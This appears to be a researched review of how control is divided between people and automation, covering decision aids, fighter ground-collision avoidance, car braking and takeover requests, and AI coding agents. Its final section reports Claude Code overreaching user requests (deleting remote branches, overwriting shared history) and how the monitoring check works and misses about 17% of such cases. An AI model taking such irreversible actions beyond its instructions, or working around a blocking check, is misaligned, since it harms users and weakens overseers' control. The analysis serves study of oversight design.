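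The form of the request could also affect how much thought an answer takes. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022) designed a task in which one person works with four simulated drones and classifies the soldiers they find as friendly, enemy or not a target. In the advice version, a message states what the drone "thinks" and the person chooses a category from a menu. In the consent version, the menu already shows the drone's choice and the person only confirms or changes it. A person can therefore accept the drone's answer without thinking in the consent version, but in the advice version she at least has to read the message and select the category.

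Automation that proposes an answer for the operator to approve saves work, and that benefit can outweigh the drawbacks. Rebensky and colleagues cite earlier research on drones in which agents that asked for consent improved performance more than manual control or full autonomy did. The likely reason is that manual control gave operators too much to do, while full autonomy left them too little involved to follow what was happening.

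### Decision aids as advisors and triggers

Someone who accepts a recommendation may have weighed it against her own view of the situation, or she may have accepted it almost without weighing it. Her answer is the same either way, but Loft (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, used response times to tell the two apart in a simulated air traffic control task.

The method has four steps:

1. Participants judge whether aircraft are heading for a conflict. They do so without an aid, with an aid that is right 75% of the time, and with an aid that is right 95% of the time.
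2. The experimenter records each answer and how long it took.
3. An *evidence accumulation model* reproduces the pattern of answers and times. In such a model, evidence for each possible answer builds up over time, and the person gives whichever answer first reaches a threshold.
4. The fitted model then gives an estimate of how the aid's advice changed the build-up of evidence.

An invented example illustrates the difference. Suppose a person needs 6 units of evidence to answer whether aircraft are in conflict or safe. The aircraft are in conflict, so evidence for "conflict" builds up at 4 units per second and evidence for "safe" at 3. Without an aid, the person correctly answers "conflict" after 1.5 seconds. Now suppose the aid wrongly advises "safe".

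| How the person uses the aid | Evidence for "conflict" | Evidence for "safe" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 4 per second | 3 per second | "Conflict" after 1.5 s |
| As an advisor | 3.2 per second | 3 per second | "Conflict" after 1.9 s |
| As a trigger | 4 per second | 5 per second | "Safe" after 1.2 s |

When the aid acts as an advisor, the person gives less weight to what she sees, but the evidence still comes from the aircraft. When the aid acts as a trigger, its advice counts as evidence and adds 2 units per second to the answer it favours. If the advice had enough weight, it could produce an answer even if she had learned nothing from the aircraft.

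Compared with working alone, people in the experiment were more accurate when the aid was right and made more errors when it was wrong. When they answered correctly despite wrong advice, they took longer than on matching cases without an aid. The advisor row shows this pattern.

People treated the 75% reliable aid mainly as an advisor, but they counted the advice of the 95% reliable aid directly as evidence. The more reliable aid also affected their answers and response times more, and they trusted it more. People who reported more trust tended to count the advice more directly as evidence, although this correlation doesn't show that trust was the cause.

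Automatically following a reliable aid isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who is right 85% of the time on her own would make fewer errors by copying an aid that is right 95% of the time. But she would also copy the 5% of its advice that is wrong, which her judgment was supposed to catch.

If people respond to recommended changes of control in the same way, improving the detector will make advisory automation behave more like decision-making automation. The person would still press the key and be the final authority on Sheridan's scale, but the recommendation would mostly determine the decision. An experimenter couldn't tell from a high acceptance rate alone whether people had judged the recommendations to be good or were accepting them without evaluating them. However, people may think more carefully when asked to hand over a task than when asked about a pair of aircraft, because their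 answer also determines what they will do next.

### Too little response and less effort

Research on fact-checking seems to point the other way. In the working paper *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky asked people online to classify statements as true or false and paid them based on their performance. An AI system estimated the probability that each statement was true. The estimates were calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the statements rated 90% likely to be true were true.

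Agarwal and colleagues measured how often people were right at each level of the AI's estimate. Let $x$ be the estimate and $V(x)$ the probability that a person who sees it classifies the statement correctly. Someone who simply followed the AI would be right with probability

$$\max(x,\,1-x)$$

When the AI was confident, $V(x)$ was clearly lower than this, so people who saw a confident estimate would have done better by copying it. Agarwal and colleagues call this under-response.

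People also put in less effort when the AI was confident, even though they didn't rely on it enough to follow it. Both can happen because effort determines how good a person's own view is, while her confidence in that view determines how much weight she gives it. According to Agarwal and colleagues, people gave the AI's estimates about the right weight but overestimated the accuracy of their own information.

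In an invented example, the AI estimates the odds that a statement is true at 9 to 1. The person's own reading suggests that it is false, and readings like hers are right 75% of the time, or 3 to 1. If the two sources are independent and true and false statements are equally common, the combined odds are 9 to 3 in favour of "true", and she should follow the AI. But if she believes the odds that her reading is right are 10 to 1, she calculates combined odds of 9 to 10 and answers "false".

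Now suppose the AI's confidence makes her read less carefully, so that her reading supports "false" by only 2 to 1. The correct odds in favour of "true" rise to 9 to 2. If she still thinks her reading supports "false" by 10 to 1, she again answers "false", and her mistake is worse than before. In the experiment, putting in less effort made people's own information only slightly less accurate, so overconfidence mattered more.

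This account also helps to explain why Olson and Sarter's pilots accepted too much while the fact-checkers accepted too little. People may refuse good recommendations when they disagree with them and accept bad ones when they haven't formed an opinion. A fact-checker who thinks a statement is false may put too much weight on her own view, but a pilot who doesn't suspect that the computer has deleted his altitude limits has no view that would stop him from approving. Olson cites another experiment in which pilots often followed risky suggestions from a route-planning aid that didn't account for where a storm was heading.

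The results of the aircraft-conflict task are also compatible with under-response. People made more errors when the aid was wrong, but that would happen to anyone who gave an imperfect aid any weight. Showing that they relied on it too much would require evidence that giving it less weight would have made them more accurate overall.

In the earlier expected-loss comparison, under-response to a recommended change of control lowers $r$, the chance that the person accepts a right proposal. For example, a driver who feels alert may refuse to hand over control even though the car has correctly measured that she is drifting out of her lane. Reduced effort raises $f$, the chance that the person accepts a wrong proposal, because they look less carefully before answering. Both make asking less useful relative to automatic switching.

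Agarwal and colleagues used their measurements to predict how well five ways of dividing the decisions would work, and then tested the predictions in a second experiment.

| Design | When the AI is confident | When the AI is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Automation and full information | AI decides | Person decides, with the AI's estimate |
| Automation and no information | AI decides | Person decides alone |
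| Full information | Person decides, with the AI's estimate | Person decides, with the AI's estimate |
| Three signals | Person decides, with a coarse version of the estimate | Person decides, with a coarse version of the estimate |
| No information | Person decides alone | Person decides alone |

The design in the first row performed best, but not distinguishably better than the one in the second row. An uncertain estimate added almost nothing to what people already knew. When the AI wasn't allowed to decide anything, people who saw its estimates were significantly more accurate than people left alone. Three coarse signals worked about as well as exact probabilities. All five predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the results.

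Applied to control, this would mean that the machine should switch by itself when its confidence is high and otherwise leave the decision to the person, with or without a recommendation. Salikutluk and colleagues' adaptive robot worked in a similar way. Advice would be most valuable where a rule or preference forbids automatic switching, because advice is then the only way to use the machine's information.

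A change of control differs from a fact-check in ways that weaken this conclusion. A handover affects what the person knows when the next decision comes, while each statement in a fact-check stands alone. The fact-checking task counted both kinds of error equally, but a false takeover of a car's brakes may do much more or much less harm than a missed one. The fact-checking AI's confidence was also well calibrated. A machine that recommends its own takeover needs to be calibrated about whether it will do better than the person over the next few minutes, which is harder to check than whether a statement is true.

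The machine's accuracy also matters. The experiment used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, by combining its estimates with the original measurements of people. The best design would still leave a substantial share of the statements to people, though far fewer than before, and would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. On tasks like this one, asking people would then have to be justified by something other than accuracy.

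### Felt control and responsibility

People may want to be asked because they want to feel in control, or because someone has to be responsible for the outcome. Philosophers and engineers use the term *meaningful human control* for an arrangement that provides both. The system's behaviour must respond to the relevant people's reasons, and responsibility for that behaviour must be traceable to at least one person.

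*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) examines whether drivers experience this kind of control. In a simulator, 24 drivers overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road while automation controlled the speed and helped steer. In every automated drive, the car headed for a motorcyclist without warning the driver, who had to steer away to prevent a crash.

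Each driver tried both shared and traded control. In the shared version, the driver felt the automation's force on the steering wheel as resistance or help. In the traded version, the driver took over by applying more than a slight force to the wheel, and the automation started to take the steering back after she had applied less force than that for over a second. She could take control immediately without asking, but she didn't decide when to give it back.

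After each drive, participants rated statements such as "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle". George and colleagues compared the ratings with measurements from the steering wheel. Drivers felt less understood by the car when their steering forces conflicted more with the automation's. In their comments, drivers said they felt less in control when the car resisted them, seemed unsafe or appeared to want something different, and more in control when it gently guided them in the direction they already wanted to go.

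These comments fit Inagaki and Sheridan's conjecture that people resist automation that stops them from doing what they want. They also imply that the right to take control isn't enough to make people feel in control, since drivers could overpower the automation in both versions. Their sense of control also depended on how much effort that took and whether the car seemed to share their aims.

The experiment provides little evidence about which kind of automation is better in general. The drivers were all between 23 and 36 and came from one university's community, and the researchers deliberately used simple versions of both designs, without takeover requests. They present the results as early evidence for their method. The correlation also has more than one possible explanation. Fighting the steering wheel may make drivers feel misunderstood, but drivers who already think the car has misjudged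 the situation will also fight the wheel more.

Feeling in control and being held responsible can come apart, because other people judge responsibility afterwards. Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, gave 300 adults a short story about a legal decision that turned out badly because someone or something had given too little weight to mitigating information. Each participant read one of three versions:

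- With low AI involvement, the AI only found and organised documents, and a human reviewer assessed the evidence.
- With moderate involvement, the AI made a recommendation and explained it, and the reviewer could inspect the evidence and reject the recommendation.
- With high involvement, the AI did most of the analysis, and the reviewer mainly checked for obvious procedural errors before confirming.

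Participants then rated how far various statements applied to the reviewer and the AI, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Average rating | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's responsibility | 5.56 | 4.44 | 3.87 |
| AI's responsibility | 1.99 | 3.22 | 4.76 |
| Reviewer's control | 5.07 | 3.94 | 3.32 |
| Decision reflected the reviewer's own judgment | 5.66 | 4.70 | 3.88 |

Two-thirds of the fall in the reviewer's responsibility came between the low and moderate versions, even though the reviewer in the moderate version could still review everything and refuse. Participants seem to have excused him partly simply because the AI had made a recommendation. They still assigned him some responsibility in the high version, where his approval was close to a formality.

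Between the moderate and high versions, the AI's responsibility rating rose by 1.54 points, while the reviewer's fell by only 0.57. A designer therefore can't assume that giving the machine more of the decision will reduce the person's responsibility by as much as it increases the machine's.

The three versions differed in what the AI did, how much authority the reviewer had and how easily he could intervene, so, as Liu and Li point out, the effects of these features can't be separated. The ratings of control also partly measure comprehension, because the stories had just described how much control the reviewer had.

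Vignettes like these measure how people assign blame. The participants judged an imaginary reviewer and never had to approve a recommendation themselves, so their answers don't show whether a real reviewer who expected less blame would check the evidence less carefully, or whether one who expected to be blamed for a machine's mistake would reject more of its recommendations.

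## Warnings and automatic takeovers in cars and aircraft

### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

In some emergencies there is no time to ask for consent, or the person who would give it is unconscious. Fighter pilots can black out in a hard turn, lose their sense of which way is up, or concentrate so hard on a target that they don't notice the ground. They may then fly a working aircraft into the ground, an accident called *controlled flight into terrain*. Such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to US Air Force statistics cited in *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16.

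The older remedy is a system that warns the pilot and shows how to avoid the ground. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) credits these warnings with a large reduction in such crashes in general. But a US defence study of fighter and attack aircraft in 2005–06 found that the crash rate hadn't changed, although the services had added many warning systems. Frequent unnecessary warnings lead pilots to turn the systems off. Pilots may also misread a warning or fly the escape manoeuvre badly, and an unconscious pilot can't respond.

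The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, flies the escape itself. It works in five steps:

1. It locates the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain.
2. It predicts the aircraft's path.
3. It works out the profile of the ground ahead from the map.
4. It compares the path with the profile to see whether a crash is imminent.
5. If so, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5g and then returns control to the pilot.

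To decide when the automatic recovery should start, engineers had pilots fly towards terrain and pull up when they reached the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. The engineers concluded that pilots would accept an automatic recovery if it was aggressive and started no more than about 1.5 seconds before the last moment it could still clear the ground. Pilots would consider an earlier recovery a nuisance. The system's allowance for errors in its map, sensors and model of the aircraft therefore had to fit within those 1.5 seconds.

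This limit helps to explain why warnings did so poorly. If $e$ is the allowance for errors and $R$ is the time the pilot needs to react, both in seconds before the last possible moment, then

$$t_{\text{recovery}} = e, \qquad t_{\text{warning}} = e + R$$

If, for illustration, a system allows 1 second for errors and a pilot takes 2 seconds to react, an automatic recovery can start 1 second before the last moment, but a warning has to sound 3 seconds before it. An alert pilot who already intends to pull up would hear many such warnings without needing any of them. Pilots may tolerate an early warning better than an early takeover, so the 1.5-second limit may not apply exactly to warnings. Even so, a warning early enough to help is more likely than an automatic recovery to seem unnecessary.

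The same problem makes automatic recovery harder in small civilian aircraft, whose autopilots generally command less than 2g. In a shallow dive at speed $v$ and angle $\gamma$, an aircraft that pulls up at $n$ times the force of gravity loses a height of roughly

$$h = \frac{v^2(1-\cos\gamma)}{(n-1)g}$$

A 2g recovery needs about four times as much height as a 5g recovery and has to start earlier. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), a contractor's report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes 53 test flights of a civilian version. This version caused few nuisance activations, and the early data suggest that a choice of several escape paths can partly make up for the weaker 2g pull.

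### Override, return of control and recorded saves

The F-16 system has a pilot override. LeClair and colleagues argue that a civilian version also needs a manual disconnect that gives the pilot control immediately, because a mistaken recovery could create a danger where there was none. They rank avoiding harm and avoiding interference above preventing collisions.

Lockheed Martin describes an F-16 case in which a student pilot in the Arizona Air National Guard lost consciousness during a high-speed manoeuvre. The system started the recovery, and the student regained consciousness in time to pull harder himself. If he had still been unconscious when the system returned control, nobody would have been flying the aircraft. LeClair and colleagues therefore consider several ways to end a civilian recovery. The autopilot could keep flying until the pilot disengages it, switch off, or return to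 the state it was in before the recovery.

Some aircraft combine a warning with a takeover. A US Navy release in Seapower describes a system for older F/A-18 Hornets that gives visual and audible warnings when a crash is nearly imminent. If the pilot doesn't respond, it levels the wings, pulls up and returns control at a safe altitude. It can't add power, because these aircraft have manual throttles. Navy squadrons tested it in 64 flights, including 16 specifically to check for false warnings and recoveries, and the Navy planned to start fitting it to the fleet in early 2026. The F-35 version, Auto GCAS, also prompts the pilot before it takes control (Host, *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As*). The Navy will also install Auto GCAS on newer Super Hornets and Growlers (Aviation Week, *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*).

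Like Inagaki's ground-avoidance example, these combined systems are at level 6 on Sheridan's scale. A pilot who does nothing may have decided against pulling up or may be unconscious, but the system has to respond the same way in either case.

When researchers asked test pilots for the highest level of automation they would be comfortable with in Auto GCAS, 65% chose level 7, where the computer acts and then informs the person. Niedober and colleagues found that 80% of the 15 engineers they surveyed also chose level 7. These results are compatible with airline pilots' preference for management by consent, because that preference weakened under time pressure and Auto GCAS acts only when there is almost no time left to ask. Test pilots who helped develop the system may also trust it more than other pilots would.

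Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. That total may be several years old, because the company's page that gives it still describes installations due in 2019 and 2020 as future plans. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* puts the total at 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), on Israel's plan to install the system, reports that the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division spoke in December 2026 of at least 13 airmen and 12 aircraft saved.

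A save is an aircraft that would presumably have crashed without the system. That presumption is reasonable because the system acts later than pilots normally pull up, but some pilots might still have recovered in the last second. Calculating a crash rate would require more than a count of saves, including the number of flight hours and the crashes that happened despite the system. LeClair and colleagues write that automatic recovery significantly reduced fighter crashes into terrain where manual systems had fallen short, but some of them had helped to develop and test the system, so they aren't disinterested. The Air Force Research Laboratory's claim that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of such crashes describes the system's capability, which may differ from its results in service.

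Counts of crashes and saves also don't measure how control is divided between person and machine. If a recovery takes five seconds of a 90-minute flight, the pilot is in control for 99.9% of it. Automatic handover in Montgomery's gauge task left students with far less of the work, but Auto GCAS seldom takes over, and when it does, it returns control within seconds.

### Collision warnings and automatic braking

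In cars, the corresponding pair is forward-collision warning and automatic emergency braking. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) classes emergency braking as traded control. A warning doesn't trade or share control, because the driver still has to decide and act.

Inagaki and Sheridan's model predicts that automatic braking prevents more accidents than a warning whenever some drivers fail to respond. This is hard to test with crash records because drivers are not assigned to cars at random. Careful drivers may be more likely to buy cars with the newest safety equipment, and those cars may also have better brakes or tyres.

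As an invented example, suppose that without either system, careful drivers would have 10 rear-end crashes per 1,000 cars and other drivers would have 20.

| | Cars with a warning | Cars with automatic braking |
|---|---|---|
| Share of careful drivers | 40% | 80% |
| Crashes per 1,000 cars without the system | 16 | 12 |
| Crashes the system prevents | 30% | 50% |
| Crashes per 1,000 cars with the system | 11.2 | 6.0 |

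The records would show 46% fewer crashes in the cars with automatic braking, but the difference would have been only 29% if the same drivers had used both kinds of car. Researchers can adjust for a driver's age or a car's model more easily than for how careful the driver is.

Drivers can also switch these systems off, which takes back control in advance for every emergency until they switch them on again. In the example, suppose a third of drivers, otherwise typical, turned off automatic braking and nobody turned off the warning. Automatic braking would then prevent 33% of crashes across all the cars that have it, barely more than the warning's 30%. It would prevent even fewer if the drivers most likely to crash were also the most likely to turn it off.

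A comparison of cars in service has to distinguish cars that have a warning or takeover system from cars in which it is on. LeClair and colleagues point out that operators in general aviation often ignore or disable collision warnings that cause too many nuisance alerts. De Winter and colleagues cite research suggesting that drivers of partly automated cars may also have trouble telling which subsystems are active. Emergency braking is one of those subsystems, and a driver who wrongly believes it is on is less vigilant without having its protection.

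Like Auto GCAS, automatic braking takes control for only seconds, so it can prevent many crashes while barely changing control share. Cruise control, in contrast, may do most of the pedal work on a long drive without measurably affecting crashes.

### Requests to take over from an automated car

Emergency systems take control from the driver, but an automated car that reaches its limits needs to give control back. *Human factors of transitions in automated driving* (Lu, Happee and colleagues, 2016) sorts such changes by who starts them, who ends up in control and, for changes that the driver starts, whether they are necessary.

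| Who starts the change | Who is in control afterwards | Necessary? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Driver | No | She feels like driving |
| Driver | Driver | Yes | She sees that the automation has failed |
| Driver | Automation | No | She wants a rest |
| Driver | Automation | Yes | She is too ill to drive |
| Automation | Driver | – | The car asks her to take over |
| Automation | Automation | – | The car brakes in an emergency |

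A takeover request is like advice in that the car can't make the driver steer. Unlike with ordinary advice, though, the current mode may be about to end even if she ignores the request. How much choice she has depends on what the car does if she doesn't respond.

The research has concentrated on how fast people respond. De Winter and colleagues cite one review of 129 experiments on how quickly drivers take over from automation and another of 189 studies on the design of takeover warnings. Results from simulators may not carry over to the road. *Do you trust me?* (Britten, Johns and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which drivers responded to takeover requests faster in real traffic than in a simulator.

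Average response times are a poor guide to the rare drivers who don't respond at all, for example because they have fallen asleep. If the automation stops driving anyway, neither it nor the driver is in control. Lu and colleagues therefore don't count this as a driving state. They note that the automation may instead carry out a pre-programmed action to reach a *minimal risk condition*, such as a standstill.

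Another illustration shows why a few silent drivers can matter more than the average delay. Suppose that a successful takeover carries an expected loss of 1, an automatic stop a loss of 5 (because another car might hit the stationary one), and a car with nobody driving a loss of 100. If 95% of drivers respond in time, the expected losses are:

| What the car does | Expected loss per request |
|---|---|
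| Asks, then ends automation whether or not the driver responds | 5.95 |
| Stops without asking | 5.00 |
| Asks, then stops if the driver doesn't respond | 1.20 |

A car that requests a takeover and then switches off its automation if the driver doesn't respond performs worse than one that never makes the request, unless more than about 96% of drivers respond. Adding an automatic stop removes most of the loss, even if drivers respond no faster. The best design here combines advice with automation that makes the decision itself, as the Navy's system does, but the automation stops the car instead of returning control.

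The illustration assumes that drivers do not intervene while the car stops. In a simulator experiment that Britten and colleagues cite, more than half of the drivers intervened when an automated car braked or steered to reach a safe state. An alert driver who intervenes might find a better place to stop than the car would, but one who has just woken up might steer into traffic.

### Drivers' reactions to automated evasive manoeuvres

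Britten and colleagues studied whether drivers would also interrupt an automated car as it avoided an obstacle. In such experiments, a hidden human driver usually controls the car in place of the automation. In this study, that driver sat in the back seat with a second set of controls, and participants knew that someone there could take over if necessary.

Thirty-six people aged 30 to 75 first spent about two hours on public roads, where control changed 20 times between manual driving, partial automation and an automated mode in which they didn't have to watch the road. Then, on a closed test track, a cardboard box appeared in the lane as the car followed another vehicle at 45 mph. The car either braked to a stop about 9 metres before the box or swerved around it, while the vehicle in front did the opposite.

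Of the 34 participants with usable video, only two intervened, one during braking and one during a swerve. Both pressed the brake pedal two to three seconds after the manoeuvre started. One then steered around the box, and the other followed much the same path as the automated car. Eleven participants reached for the controls. Twelve had been looking away from the road just before the manoeuvre, and none of them intervened.

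Britten and colleagues conclude that most participants trusted the car enough to leave it alone. But the researchers didn't ask about trust, and participants may have relied on the person in the back seat or been unsure what to do. With so few people, the result is compatible with a true intervention rate of about 1% to 20%. That range overlaps with the rates in an earlier simulator experiment, where drivers interrupted automated emergency braking 15.7% to 25.5% of the time, sometimes causing a collision.

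The manoeuvres were also designed to be gentle, at about 0.3g. Britten and colleagues report that the car was 1.5 seconds from the box when it reacted, but at the distance and speed they give, 78 metres and 20 metres per second, it would have been almost four seconds away. The simulated emergencies left at most a third of a second. Drivers who let a car avoid a box in good time may well still grab the wheel when a crash seems certain.

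Nearly every participant therefore could have vetoed the car's manoeuvre but didn't. This was the right decision, because the car handled the box correctly, but it doesn't show that they would have vetoed a wrong manoeuvre. Britten and colleagues cite other experiments in which drivers supervised partial automation that failed to avoid an object. Some of these drivers hit the object even though their eyes were on the road and their hands were on the wheel.

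### Intervening too early or too late

A supervisor who may intervene at any time has to decide when to do so. Dekker and Woods studied this problem in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999). They looked at a proposed form of air traffic control in which aircraft would choose their own routes and keep themselves apart, and controllers would step in only when something went wrong.

Four controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher, who plans and follows flights for an airline, worked through imagined incidents under the proposed rules. In one, an aircraft lost its radio and stopped reporting its altitude near two crossing streams of traffic. Its pilot had just reported starting a climb, so controllers could not tell how high it was or where it would go.

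One controller proposed taking charge of all incoming aircraft, but others objected that there were too many to handle. Requiring every pilot to announce each manoeuvre would produce too many messages. Taking charge of only the nearest aircraft would leave them mixed with others whose pilots were still choosing their own paths. A general warning wouldn't help much, because nobody knew what the silent aircraft would do. Eventually, one controller asked whether they had to do anything.

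Dekker and Woods see a dilemma in when an air traffic controller should intervene. A controller who intervenes early doesn't yet know which aircraft are in danger, so she has to restrict many of them with little evidence to justify it. If she waits, she learns which few are in danger, but then has very little time to give them detailed instructions.

Suppose a controller can pick one moment to act. She succeeds if she has understood the problem by then and can still fix it, and these two events are independent.

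| Minutes after the first sign | She understands the problem | She can still fix it | She succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| 3 | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| 5 | 90% | 20% | 18% |

Even at the best of these moments, she fails almost two-thirds of the time. Experience may not help much. A controller who has had a narrow escape is likely to intervene earlier next time, but she never finds out whether she needed to. She may gradually go back to waiting longer, until she has another narrow escape.

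When an alarm tells the supervisor when to step in, whoever sets its threshold still has to choose between early and late intervention. Dekker and Woods distinguish an *anomaly*, which is something unusual in the process, from an *exception*, which is when whoever is in charge isn't handling it well. Machines can often detect anomalies by measurement, but recognizing an exception requires judging someone else's ability to cope.

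Auto GCAS largely avoids this difficulty because of when it intervenes. A pilot who hasn't pulled up 1.5 seconds before the last moment probably isn't coping, whatever the reason. The system can rely on this timing because the ground doesn't move, the system has a map of it, and one standard manoeuvre is usually enough. The controllers Dekker and Woods describe had neither a reliable prediction nor an obvious remedy.

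Dekker and Woods have limited evidence. The simulated incident they describe in detail involved six people around a static display, with no time limit, and tested rules that didn't yet exist. It shows that experienced people could fail to agree on a response, but it can't support the claim that no training would resolve the dilemma. Dekker and Woods do report that their other simulated incidents led to the same trade-offs.

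One recommendation is for the machine to report continuously how hard it is working to keep control, instead of sounding an alarm when it reaches its limit. The supervisor could then look into a problem before having to take over. A driver might see that the car was having more trouble following the lane markings well before it asked her to steer. But constant reports could also overload the supervisor. The air traffic controllers had rejected constant announcements from pilots because they would be too busy to listen.

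## AI agents that ask and AI agents that proceed

People who work with AI agents can also get more messages than they have time to read. An *AI agent* is a language model that can use tools to act, for example by editing files, running commands or sending messages. Many agents ask for permission before acting, and a developer may have to answer dozens or hundreds of these requests a day, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

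Anthropic develops Claude Code, a programming agent, and publishes data on how people use it. The agent is in control while it chooses and carries out steps without waiting, and the person is in control when the next step depends on her decision.

### Four ways to divide control

Under *approval before each action*, the agent proposes a command or a change to a file and waits for the person to approve it. This was Claude Code's default until August 2026. It is level 5 on Sheridan's scale, and Shekhar and colleagues would call it requesting authorisation. Control passes to the person according to a fixed rule, so harmless and dangerous commands produce the same kind of prompt.

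With *standing permission*, the user decides in advance what the agent may do without asking. She can write a rule that allows certain commands, or confine the agent to a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits the damage it can do. The agent asks her only when an action falls outside those limits.

With an *automatic check*, a second AI model decides which actions may run. Claude Code's version is called auto mode. If the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. Claude Code goes back to asking the person only after three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session.

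The agent may also stop to ask because the request is unclear or because it has found several ways to carry it out. In these cases, the model doing the work also decides when it needs a person's input.

| Design | Who or what decides that the person should decide | If the person doesn't respond |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | A fixed rule in the product | The agent waits |
| Standing permission | The user, in advance | The agent continues within the limits |
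| Automatic check | A second model and a count of its blocks | The agent continues until it reaches the count |
| Agent stops to ask | The agent | The agent waits |

A session can combine all four, and the user can interrupt the agent under any of them.

A user who clicks "don't ask again" lets the agent decide about all similar commands, not just the one being approved, so the click is a change of control even though it answers an ordinary prompt. By June 2026, 62% of users had either clicked it for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer, or used a mode that skips all prompts. Half had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any command, or any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. Depending on how one reads Anthropic's percentages, between a quarter and a half of all active users had a rule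 this broad.

### One coding task in three modes

Suppose a developer asks the agent to fix a failing test and "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on the same code. Remote branches are on a shared server, and colleagues may be using them. The table applies the rules in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* to this invented task.

| The agent's step | Approval before each action | Rule that allows any shell command | Auto mode |
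|---|---|---|---|
| Reads and searches the code | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Edits a file in the project | Asks | Asks | Runs |
| Runs the tests | Asks | Runs | Runs after a check |
| Sends the fix to its own working branch | Asks | Runs | Runs after a check |
| Deletes all remote branches whose names match a pattern | Asks | Runs | The check blocks it |

The last step comes from a real incident at Anthropic. The check should block it because the request was vague, the deletion can't be undone, and the user may have meant only the branches on her own computer.

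With approval before each action, the developer gets four prompts, and the dangerous one comes after three harmless ones. With the broad rule, she gets a prompt about the harmless edit and none about the deletion. In auto mode she gets no prompts. After the block, the agent might choose to return control by listing the old branches and asking her which ones to delete. If it instead tries three forbidden deletions in a row, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If there is no user interface, Claude Code ends the process instead, much as an automated car might stop if its driver doesn't respond.

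The check works in two stages. A fast filter, tuned to block when in doubt, gives a yes or no. If it flags an action, the same model reasons about the case at more length and makes the final decision. The check receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the check to a wrong decision.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real cases of overreach missed |
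|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

In the overreach cases, Claude went beyond what an Anthropic employee had asked for. There were only 52 of these cases, so the 17% is about nine of them, and the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user asked Claude to "clean up" a set of proposed changes, and the check treated this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. A machine reviewer that replaces a person therefore still has to judge how much a short instruction was meant to permit.

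The limits of three and 20 blocks determine when control returns to the user, but an agent reaches them mostly by continuing to try after it is blocked. If the check wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, independently each time, an agent would need about 5,000 harmless actions to reach 20 blocks. The chance that three harmless actions in a row would all be blocked is about one in 16 million. A single dangerous action doesn't return control either. If the check blocks it, the agent tries something else, and if the check misses it, the action runs. The user has no say unless the agent chooses to ask.

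### How users' choices change with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026, when approval before each action was still the default. A *turn* lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent ran without any manual approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
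| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. In its view, new users rarely need to interrupt because they approve each action, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. People who approve fewer actions may therefore still be watching the agent.

Interruptions per turn may be a poor measure of how closely users watch an agent, though, because turns differ in length. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and found that a novice's prompt typically sets off about five actions and an expert's about 12. If newer and experienced users differed by the same amount, newer users would interrupt once per 100 actions and experienced users about once per 133. This is only an illustration, because the paper defines an expert as someone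 who knows the subject of the task well, and that person may be new to Claude Code. Still, users could interrupt more turns while stopping a smaller share of the agent's actions.

Between August and December 2025, human interventions per session among Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Fewer interventions may mean Claude needed less correction or people were checking less.

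The rise in automatic approval also has more than one possible cause. Users may come to trust the agent, or they may take time to find the setting. People who dislike handing over control may stop using the product long before their 750th session, which would raise the rate of automatic approval among experienced users even if nobody changed their habits.

How much control people keep depends heavily on which decisions one counts. In the 400,000 sessions, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. They also paid more attention to plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presented for approval but only 3% of its requests to run a command or make a change.

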